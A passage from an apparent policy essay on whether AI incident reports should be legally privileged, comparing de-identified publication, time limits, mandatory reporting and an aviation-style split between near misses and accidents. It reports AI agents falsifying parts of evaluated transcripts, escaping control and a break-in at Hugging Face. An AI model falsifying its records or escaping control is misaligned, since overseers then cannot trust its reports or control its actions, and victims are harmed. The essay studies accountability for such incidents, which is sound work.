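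The logs may also be incomplete or false. OpenAI failed to preserve about 10% of the records of its agents' activity, according to Fortune (2026). METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, although only on a small scale. For the reply to work in AI, the law would have to make developers keep their logs and write a plain factual account of each serious incident, with dates, affected parties and known effects, and neither the logs nor the account should be privileged.

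**Publishing de-identified lessons** would give the public some of the benefit. Anyone running agents could use the advice to check a test environment's internet access, and the advice needn't name the company whose incident prompted it. An intermediary could also publish yearly totals for all its members, which would make it harder for the industry to understate how often agents escape control. But a customer choosing between two developers, or a victim looking for the one responsible, would need to know which company was involved.

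**Time limits** work better for secrecy about a technical flaw than for a legal privilege. Members can publish a lesson once they have fixed the fault, perhaps after 90 days. But if the privilege expired after two years, a plaintiff with four years to sue under California's unfair-competition law could wait for it to lapse, and a company's lawyers would advise it to write its report expecting the plaintiff to read it. A privilege that outlasted the deadline for suing would reassure the company, but it would expire too late to help the victim.

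**Mandatory reporting alongside the channel** is the best of these replies, because it lets a regulator act without relying on the company's goodwill. But the regulator must be free to use what it receives, which Moran's bill would largely prevent. Serious incidents also need an investigator whose work the company can't restrict. METR acknowledged that its judgment calls in drafting and redaction were affected by not wanting to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, though it stood by its conclusions. An intermediary that depended on its members' cooperation would face the same pressure. According to The Decoder, METR has also called on AI companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations.

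In aviation, NASA takes reports of near misses but leaves accidents to investigators. AI reporting could follow the same division. The Hugging Face break-in would then go to public investigators without any privilege, and the warning signs that OpenAI's team saw in May would go to the confidential channel.

The privilege would weaken cases like California's. A report from late May would be strong evidence that OpenAI knew about the danger before the attack, but the state couldn't use it if it were privileged. The state could still demand the team's ordinary messages and question the people who wrote them. Without the privilege, OpenAI might not have written such a report, and in fact the warning didn't even reach its own incident managers.
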